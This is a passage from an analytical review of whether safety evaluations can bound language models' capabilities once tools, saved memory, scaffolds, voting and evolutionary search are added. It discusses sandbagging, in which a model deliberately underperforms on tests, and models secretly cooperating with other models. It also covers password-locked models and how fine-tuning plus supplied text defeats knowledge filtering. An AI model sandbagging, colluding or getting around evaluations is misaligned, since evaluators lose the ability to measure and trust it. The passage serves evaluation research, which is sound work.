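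The share of the gain credited to the calculator is probably somewhat too large, because the calculator models also learned from better examples. When Xu and Wang prepared worked examples for the calculator, they corrected arithmetic errors in the original set and replaced many wrong answers with right ones, some of which came from a program that solves Countdown exactly.

Zhai and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied only the number of searches. Besides the comparison questions, they used 100 questions that require two searches in sequence, such as one about the nationality of a film's director that doesn't name the director. The table shows the share of questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The fine-tuned model was trained on 200 expert examples, and the third model was trained on the same 200 questions by reinforcement learning.

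| Searches allowed | Released model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 72% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

The first column exaggerates what searching adds. The prompt told the released model to search before answering, which probably lowered its score when it could not search. On the comparison questions, that model scored 6% without searching, while the version fine-tuned on 200 examples scored 67%, and 200 examples could hardly have taught it that many facts. The middle column is a better guide, and it still shows a gain of about 50 points from two searches.

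Most of that gain came with the first two searches, and the next three added almost nothing. We can't infer much about the model from this plateau, because each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the answer, and once the model had found those two, it had nothing more to look up. With a larger library and harder questions, the gains could level off after a different number of searches.

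Training added much less than searching. With five searches allowed, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the released model never solved, and failed one that the released model had solved. Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that training enlarged what the model can do. Six questions are too few to prove that, and a model could still have a success rate of over 4% on a question it failed 64 times in a row. They themselves found that training mostly shifted probability among search strategies the model already had.

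### Knowledge missing from the weights

In most experiments, researchers can't be sure which facts a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training models from scratch and controlling the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For others, the team first filtered out documents on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a long list, which came to 8% or 9% of the total. To keep the amount of training text equal, the team repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models.

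The researchers measured the missing knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology. Because a model could score 46% on the original set by choosing the longest answer, they removed questions that models could guess without reading them. They also scored answers one at a time so a model could not compare the options. In that form, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

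The filtered models can be compared with a model whose knowledge is hidden rather than absent. O'Brien and colleagues made one by suppressing the same knowledge in the unfiltered model after training, using a method that scrambles its internal calculations on dangerous topics. When they then fine-tuned that model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the suppressed knowledge quickly came back. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models this knowledge. They substantially resisted even 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas earlier protections usually failed within a few hundred steps. An outsider who wants to restore the knowledge therefore has to teach the model the subject, which requires a good collection of texts.

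A prompt can supply information that was filtered out of a model's training data, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data with 1,000 questions that another model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The instructions were to make the questions hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, which added a few hundred words, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

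This counts against the bounded view if that view covers everything people can do with a model. A tester who measured the filtered model without documents would have found a real and durable gap in its knowledge, but the score would have been a poor guide to what someone with a search engine could get from it. Adding the suppression method to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

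The test was easy, though, because each answer lay in a short passage that the model only had to read. Planning a long laboratory project from hundreds of conflicting papers would be much harder, and these small models, which were not trained as assistants, would probably do badly at it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that giving a model a search tool may provide little extra help to an attacker, who could use the same tool directly.

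### Memory between sessions

The documents in these experiments came from people, but a system can also write its own by saving notes in one session and reading them in the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) observes that safety testing is based on the assumption that the model is frozen, so that users get what the testers examined. Saved notes and retrieved documents change the system without changing the model's weights.

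Saving notes between attempts can greatly reduce the number a model needs to complete a task, because each attempt can build on earlier ones. Suppose a task has ten obstacles in a row, and a model has a 10% chance of getting past each. If every session starts afresh and ends at the first failure, the model gets through all ten about once in ten billion sessions. If it can recognise each success and save the method for next time, it needs about 90 sessions on average. A tester who ran a thousand sessions without saved notes would almost certainly see no success, and might conclude that the task was far beyond the model's ability.

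Lin and Xu extend their token argument to memory. They argue that a method that needs more storage than fits in the model's context, the text it can process at once, becomes feasible with outside storage. Their informal version is flawed because a large enough method would still exceed their token budget, which counts every token that passes to and from a tool. They assume that each use of the storage takes a small, fixed number of tokens, but filling *n* separate cells takes at least *n* uses if each use handles one cell. The claim holds if one call can run a program that fills many cells, or if the system can drop old text from the context as it goes. Many scaffolds drop old text this way, including the one McFadyen and colleagues used for their long attempts.

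A defender of the bounded view can correctly reply that notes are just a longer prompt, and that the weights already determine how the model responds to every possible prompt. But testers at release cannot test the model with notes that do not exist yet. Those notes may later include facts about one company's network, or methods that took months of trial and error to find.

Changing the weights during use would go further than supplying tools or outside information. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever a user accepts or corrects a suggestion. After six months of work with security researchers, it might know much more about attacking software than it did when testers examined it. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights, though an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store. The Initiative bases its argument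 on scenarios rather than experiments, and says the leading models do not yet learn continuously at scale. If they did, each update would count as further training, and premise 1 of the bounded view, that the weights do not change after release, would be false.

### What the model itself contributes

Defenders of the bounded view can accept all these gains but attribute them to the tools. They can argue that the model contributes only its skill in using the tools, and that this skill is in the weights, where careful testers can measure it.

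One way to test the reply is to keep the tools the same and change the model. If a weaker model or a short script does as well with those tools, the stronger model has added nothing. If the score falls sharply without the stronger model, that model contributes a lot, even if it could do nothing without the tools.

By this test, all of the capability in the random oracle example comes from the tool. The result is similar for Countdown if the tool is a Python interpreter rather than a calculator. Four numbers can be combined in at most 7,680 ways, so a short program can try them all in a moment. The best of Xu and Wang's models, trained with a different form of reinforcement learning, solved 66% of the problems in one attempt. A person with the interpreter can already do better, so the model would not add to any concern about people solving Countdown.

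Other tasks need both the model and the interpreter. One of Lin and Xu's examples asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to fit inside a circle. Qwen3-8B first turned the geometry into an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and printed the answer. The interpreter could not have found the equation, and the model would have struggled to check 10,000 cases in text. Dividing credit for the answer between them makes little sense, since removing either one loses nearly all of it.

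In Glazunov and Brand's security tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo performed far worse than GPT-4 Turbo even though both had the same debugger. A clearer prompt might have narrowed the gap, but most of it probably came from differences between the models.

Further training can improve a model's skill at using tools. Cheng and colleagues describe a counting problem that a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model got wrong without such training. It reasoned in text, then ran one short program at the end to check its answer. The program used the same wrong assumptions, and rounding hid the fact that the result was not a whole number. A version trained to alternate between text and code got the right answer.

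Training of the same kind, using examples from a stronger model, raised a 4-billion-weight model's score with Python on a set of competition problems from 58.3% to as much as 82.5%. Testing the original model with an interpreter would have greatly underestimated how well it could later use one. One version of the training also lowered the model's accuracy without Python on another set of problems, from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model had begun to write programs in its answers and make up their output.

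Weaker models can also gain a lot. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that code tools helped models of different sizes, and that reinforcement learning added most to the smaller ones. After full training, Cheng and colleagues' models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025. Both scores are so close to 100% that it is unclear whether good tools narrow the gap between strong and weak models or the test was too easy to reveal it.

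Even if a model's skill is fixed, people can do more with its work as computers get faster. Suppose a model writes a program that tries every nine-digit code. On a computer a thousand times faster, that program can try every twelve-digit code in the same time, although the model's weights have not changed. A program written by a person would gain just as much, so the improvement comes from the computer. What the model adds can therefore be limited while the whole system's abilities keep growing.

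The bounded view's reply is strongest as a claim about the difference between having the model and not having it. That difference is often what matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, since withholding the model would not take the tools away from anyone. Measuring it requires people or weaker models to attempt the same dangerous task with the same tools. Glazunov and Brand's comparison of two models is a small example, but it used short test programs rather than real targets. The difference can also shrink after release if a new tool works without a model, or grow if only a capable model can operate the new tool, as with the debugger.

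## Whether composition, search and scaffolds have a limit

A scaffold can break a task into steps, call the model on each one and keep searching until a check passes. The unbounded view depends on this, because it holds that many small steps can achieve what no single step could. That is correct in theory, since a model with unlimited outside memory can carry out any computation. In practice, errors accumulate over long tasks, and someone has to work out the steps.

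### What universality proves

A language model reads a limited amount of text at a time. If its sampling routine always takes the most likely token, the model can face only a finite number of situations, so some computations are beyond it however long it runs. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an outside memory removes this restriction. The experiment connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a store of labelled text and left the weights alone. A short controlling program ran a loop:

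1. The program takes the next prompt from the memory and fills in any stored values that it mentions.
2. The model completes the prompt.
3. The program looks in the answer for instructions to set a label to a value, and updates the memory.
4. One of these updates chooses the next prompt, and the loop begins again.

Schuurmans used the loop to simulate a universal Turing machine, a theoretical device that can run any computer program, given enough memory and time. The machine has 15 internal states and reads a tape of zeros and ones. At each step, a table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Schuurmans turned each state into a prompt. Because there are two possible symbols and one state ignores the symbol, the model could face only 29 different prompts. It answered all 29 correctly, and without random sampling it would give the same answers every time,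 so the simulation stays correct for as long as it runs.

The system therefore has no limit in principle on what it can compute, but this is only weak evidence of what people can do with the model. The prompts already contained the machine's table, so the model only had to pick between two written-out alternatives. A lookup table with 29 entries could replace the model. Almost any system that follows rules reliably becomes computationally universal once it has memory and a loop, and Flan-U-PaLM did not follow rules especially well. Schuurmans found its behaviour brittle, failed to get the method working with some other models, and could not get reliable answers once a condition had an "else" branch.

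Schuurmans had foreseen part of this objection and restricted the controlling program to pattern matching and simple counting, which are not universal by themselves. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still treats the outside program as a weakness in the result, and argues that language models are universal without one. But even a proof without a controlling program would leave the practical question open, because a universal machine can run an attack only after someone has written it. A home computer is also universal, but that doesn't mean it can break into a power grid. The simulation is also extremely slow, because each call to the model moves the machine by one cell. At one call per second, a million steps would take about 12 days.

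### How errors add up over a long task

Schuurmans could check every prompt in advance because there were only 29. On most long tasks, the model receives prompts that nobody has tested, and it gets some of them wrong. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes an *s*-step task with probability *p*ˢ. At 99% per step, it completes a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time.

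Voting can improve this enormously. If the scaffold asks three times at each step and takes the majority answer, then on a choice between two options the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 99.97% of the time, and the model completes 1,000 such steps about 74% of the time. This takes three times the compute of a single vote per step and makes success roughly 17,000 times as likely. With five votes per step, the model completes all 1,000 steps 99% of the time.

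As with votes on whole answers, voting on steps makes things worse when the model is usually wrong:

| Accuracy of one answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.999% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |

With two options, voting helps only a model that is right more than half the time. With many options, a correct answer that appears 40% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. A small prompt change that raises accuracy on a two-option step from 45% to 55% could therefore make an otherwise infeasible long task possible, though raising 55% to 99.97% by voting takes more than a thousand votes.

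The errors must also be independent. Suppose a model always gets 990 of the 1,000 steps right and always gets the other ten wrong. Its average accuracy is 99%, but voting can't complete the task, because the model makes the same ten mistakes every time.

If an accurate verifier checks each step, the model no longer needs most of its answers to be correct. A step that succeeds 40% of the time takes 2.5 attempts on average, so a 1,000-step task needs about 2,500 answers. A verifier that can check only the finished result is much less useful. Even at 99% accuracy per step, only about one complete run in 23,000 is correct, so getting a correct run takes about 23 million steps on average. Voting at each step gives a 74% chance of success with 3,000 answers. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the same ceiling applies as in repeated sampling.

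### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

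Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned its next move and the new position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. At each step the scaffold kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong answer, the chance of completing *s* steps is

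(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The model made roughly one error per thousand answers. At that rate, its chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero if the winning answer needs a lead of one vote (*k* = 1), about 35% with *k* = 2 and 99.9% with *k* = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3, and the run finished without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long takes slightly more than ten times as much computation.

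The errors were not completely independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around a tenth of the time, and badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning. The scaffold threw out both kinds, which reduced the number of steps where the first two answers were both wrong. On a less uniform task, one step with a persistent error could still stop the whole task.

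GPT-4.1 mini on its own would have gone wrong long before the millionth move, so a tester who ran it alone would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do inside this scaffold. But people defined the steps and wrote the strategy into the prompt, though models asked to solve the puzzle most often suggest the same strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program also solves the puzzle. They wanted to know whether a model can carry out a known plan reliably. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or whether finding the division would take too much computing. In an early experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had the model propose ways to split the problem and vote on them, with promising results.

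An attack on a computer network would be harder to divide. Its steps differ in kind, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and a wrong action may alert the defenders. Voting still helps if it happens before the system acts.

### Models that divide the work themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the work. Their scaffold keeps a long prompt outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The model first sees only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the prompt, cuts it into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the stored results. At recursion depth 1, these calls go to an ordinary language model. At greater depths, each called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls.

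The table shows scores on two tests. OOLONG questions require the model to classify almost every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs questions require it to compare almost every pair of entries. The inputs were about 131,000 tokens long for OOLONG and 32,000 for OOLONG-Pairs, well within the 272,000 that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, can read at once.

| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
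|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Python, no calls to models | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which passed its calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, was still improving on OOLONG-Pairs at depth 3. With the same scaffold, Qwen3-Coder did best at depth 1 and then got worse. Zhang and colleagues blame mistakes in the code it wrote, which spread to nested calls. The step arithmetic would predict an earlier peak for a model that makes more errors. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so small differences between depths mean little.

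Hints about how to divide a problem can matter as much as recursion. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of connected parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues added hints to the recursion. On the mathematics problems in that set, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%. Someone who finds a better way to divide problems after a model's release can therefore improve a system without changing its weights or tools.

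A small reproduction by Wang (2026), *Think, But Don't Overthink*, was less encouraging. Wang ran each test once, on 20 questions. Depth 2 was never better than depth 1 and was usually worse. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG alone, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from zero to 42.1% at depth 1, but at least part of that gain probably came from formatting. Wang's notes describe a run in which the unaided model scored zero because it explained its answers at length instead of giving them in the required form. On a simple search for a phrase in a long text, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 344.5 at depth 2. In one case it answered a question about "magic numbers" in the text with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

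*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why separate calls can help. Yang and colleagues trained some models to solve nested problems in one growing text, and others to solve each subproblem in a fresh context containing only that subproblem. With enough training data, both did well on problems like those in training. The models that read the whole text failed on modestly longer problems, while those with separate contexts stayed accurate at much greater lengths. A model that sees everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer during training. This supports Meyerson and colleagues' decision to show each call only what it needed, although Yang and colleagues changed the training as well as the scaffold.

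### Search with an automatic evaluator

In the Towers of Hanoi, the right plan was known from the start. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, looks for programs that nobody has written yet. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that runs a program and scores it.
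2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database, which at first holds only the starting program, and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the best correct programs to the database and returns to step 2.

It also keeps a variety of programs in the database, so that the search doesn't fill up with near-copies of the current leader.

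AlphaEvolve does no training on the target problem (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026), so any gains it makes come while the model runs, with its weights fixed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has produced a significant number of results better than any previously known.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly worked in a "search mode", in which the programs it improved were themselves search methods. The model wrote these programs, and ordinary computers then ran them on a large scale, which takes much less compute per candidate than running the model. The search can therefore examine many candidates for each program the model writes.

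People designed AlphaEvolve's search loop, and the language model only makes proposals within it. *AgentDiscover* (2026), a successor, keeps the automatic scoring but lets an agent, a model that chooses its own next actions, run the search. It clears the agent's context from time to time, which lowers the cost and helps the agent find new ideas. Because the agent does some of the work that AlphaEvolve's scaffold did, the quality of the search depends more on the model's weights.

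### Where the new result comes from

A discovery of this kind could be due to the model's proposals, the evaluator or the number of trials. Suppose a record-breaking program is 100 improvements away from the starting program, and one proposal in 100 makes the next improvement. A search that keeps every improvement needs 10,000 proposals on average. A model that had to make all 100 improvements at once would succeed about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts, so sampling alone would almost certainly never find the program.

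The example works only because the evaluator gives each intermediate program a higher score than the last. If the score showed only whether a program had broken the record, the search would have no basis for choosing between intermediate programs and would be no better than repeated sampling. How often the proposals improve the program matters just as much. If only one in a billion did, the search would need 100 billion proposals.

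A useful evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The results depended a good deal on those experts, and an attacker without similar knowledge might get much less from the same software.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, but most proposals did not contribute to the best final program. The chain of programs from the starting point to the best final one was typically six steps long in mathematics and four in programming, compared with 100 in the example above. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

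The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design and edits that added an outside software library were less frequent but more likely to raise the score, although the automatic labels for library edits matched human labels poorly. A rising score can therefore reflect a new idea, small adjustments to an old one, or a tool that someone else wrote.

A higher score can also reflect a flaw in the evaluator. The programming problems had public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which were withheld from it. Judged by the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, meaning that they had tailored their programs to the public tests. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

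The details of the search procedure may matter less than they seem. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The models and budgets may have differed, but the result suggests that outsiders can reproduce much of the benefit without the original software.

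The time each trial takes may be the tightest practical limit. If a computer can test a program in a second, testing 10,000 proposals takes under three hours. If each test is a day-long laboratory experiment, testing that many takes 27 years, unless the experimenter can run many at once. This kind of search should therefore help much more with attacking software that the attacker can copy and test than with work that depends on slow physical experiments.

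### What scaffolds have added in practice

Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of security tests from near zero to perfect, but the original prompt had allowed no reasoning. Several later studies compare scaffolds that already let a model reason and use tools.

In February 2026 METR tested whether two popular commercial scaffolds would raise its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again in a simple loop. In Triframe, the model gives advice, generates several possible actions and rates them before one is carried out. METR compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5.

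Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed its result. Some failures reflected a mismatch with the test. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who did not exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following a plan that had stopped working. METR noted that people mostly use these products interactively, and that its adaptations of them were rough.

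Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT reached a very different conclusion using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models under various scaffolds. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens.

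These figures depend heavily on what the scaffolds are compared against. Gundlach and colleagues measured most effects against one general scaffold, and they note that the alternatives would look far better still against a baseline without tools. The specialised scaffolds may also be fitted too closely to their benchmarks to help on other tasks. There was too little data over time to estimate how much room for improvement remains.

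*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models tried 139 questions, three times each, under ReAct and two scaffolds with separate planning stages. The largest difference between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

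The 28 points probably overstate what planning adds. The two planning scaffolds shared one set of tools, while ReAct, which fell clearly behind, had a different web tool and no text editor. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may add less when the model already reasons at length.

### Why the measured effects differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. METR gave its models large token budgets and measured how long a task they could complete. Gundlach and colleagues measured cost as well as accuracy. A scaffold that wastes fewer tokens could cut costs a hundredfold without changing METR's result. The saving still matters for an inability claim, because an attacker can spend it on more attempts.

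The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. ReAct and Triframe already give a model tools, feedback and many chances to correct itself, which left little for Claude Code and Codex to improve. Naptime's baseline was a prompt with none of these. Gains over a competent baseline are likely to be smaller, though Starace's comparison suggests they can still be substantial for some models.

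Tasks also differ in what holds a model back. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 alone scored zero on questions about documents of 6 to 11 million tokens because the text did not fit in its context. Keeping the text in a Python session raised its score to 88%, and recursion then added only about 4 points. A scaffold brings a large gain when it removes the main obstacle, and further work on the same obstacle adds little. A different obstacle may then become the main one, so a plateau with one kind of scaffold is weak evidence about how much another kind would help.

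The same scaffold can help one model and harm another. Recursion to depth 3 suited GPT-5 but not Qwen3-Coder, and METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a specialised scaffold made some models better and others worse. They speculate that developers may gain an advantage by training a model inside the scaffold they sell with it. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most. A scaffold that added little to a developer's last model may therefore add much more to the next.

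## Whether a ceiling can be measured before release

Even if the gains from training, tools and scaffolds have a limit, a developer can rely on that limit only by finding it before release. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, such as break into a practice server. But a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon.

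### The case that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart build their argument against upper bounds on this asymmetry. It has four premises:

1. A failed test shows only that one way of using the model did not work.
2. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the best a model can do.
3. Further training, new scaffolds and new ways of interacting with a model can turn failure into success, as happened on CyberSecEval 2.
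4. A model can also learn from the text in front of it. One that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might manage them all after reading the right material.

They conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, and that failing to bring out an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

The premises are well supported. The second has a parallel in task complexity, which no algorithm can compute for every task. In support of the third, McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains from larger token budgets reflect their own test set-up and do not rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or tools. The first conclusion therefore follows if "establish" means "prove". The second conclusion needs more support, because a failed test is stronger evidence that an ability is missing the more likely the testers were to find it if it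 was there.

A failed test multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by

P(failure | dangerous) / P(failure | safe).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result, obtained within a feasible budget, can shift the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed on average once in 10,000 independent attempts and a safe one never would. A thousand failures in a row would lower the odds of danger by only about 10%. Ten thousand would lower them by 63%, and a hundred thousand would almost rule danger out.

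More attempts help only if the testers' method would sometimes work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method would miss an ability the model has, however often the testers repeated it. Then even unlimited attempts can do no more than halve the odds. For someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the best a failed test can do is this:

| Chance that the method misses a real ability | Chance of danger after a failed test |
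|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right about any test whose miss rate is high or unknown. A test with a known, low miss rate would give strong evidence, though not proof.

Evaluators can miss a danger even with good elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that a proxy task supports a claim of inability only if anyone able to do the dangerous task must also be able to do the proxy. If there is another route to the same harm, a model can fail every proxy and still be dangerous.

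### Testers who stand in for attackers

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for deliberate misuse. An attacker can use only the abilities that people manage to bring out, so testers need only be better than attackers at finding routes to harm and getting the model to follow them, even if they don't find the model's true limit. This is more plausible if testers have advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

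*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns the same idea into a method. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the harm particular models will do in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task, elicits the models' best performance on it and extrapolates to the real case. To get a bound, the developer replaces each person or model it does not trust with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous.

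Redwood distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what people could get a model to do by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do if something it encounters in use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. Barnett and Thiergart make nearly the same distinction, between misuse by people and harm by a system acting on its own.

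For the human kind, the argument rests on comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of potential attackers. Redwood's example is a test team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled. If the team cannot get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists are unlikely to succeed.

The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can bound what a model could ever do, while Redwood claims a bound on what certain people will do with it under fixed conditions. Redwood's bound can hold even if nobody knows the limit of what the model could ever do.

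Testers' efforts are harder to compare with attackers' as attackers get stronger. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not national governments, whose abilities are secret. They add that a government may find it easier to do the work itself than to get a model to do it, unless the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks much cheaper. Developers do not always make this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer's framework for promising intensive elicitation without explaining why it would match what attackers might do, even though the developer concedes in the framework that others may try much harder.

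Redwood also admits that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Thousands of people may spend years improving scaffolds and training methods, and no test team can do all that in advance. Redwood therefore limits its bound to a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. When either changes, the developer has to forecast the improvement or test again.

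Retesting works well for a model that stays on the developer's servers. As researchers publish better methods, the test team can use them too and so keep its lead over lone attackers. If a new method makes the model dangerous, the developer can restrict access. Once the weights are public, the developer can still learn from a retest that the model has become dangerous, but can no longer restrict access to it. Measuring in advance with Redwood's method therefore gives a bound only for a limited period, while openly released weights stay available indefinitely.

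### Models that do worse in tests than in use

A model may underperform for reasons unrelated to the testers' skill. It may be reluctant to do harmful tasks, or imitate a human approach when another would suit it better. It may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to look safer than it is.

The usual remedy for sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks until it does its best. The developer then has to argue that a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, and that training would correct this. Redwood gives an example of how the first claim can fail. A developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set, and one of the test tasks measures whether the model can secretly cooperate with other models. If the model sandbags only on that task, training doesn't correct the behaviour, and the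 low score understates the model's ability.

The second step depends on having good solutions to train on. People can write example solutions only for tasks they can do. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but the model has to try a good strategy before training can reward it, and a sandbagging model might avoid trying one. Testers can sometimes work around this problem by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it.

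Barnett and Thiergart think this almost entirely undermines claims that an autonomous system lacks an ability. A system might discover a type of software vulnerability that no human knows, and nobody could write examples of it. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question, and suggests checking how well evaluators can elicit abilities when they already know how strong those abilities are.

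### Abilities hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they could measure the model's performance with the password, they knew how much ability there was to recover.

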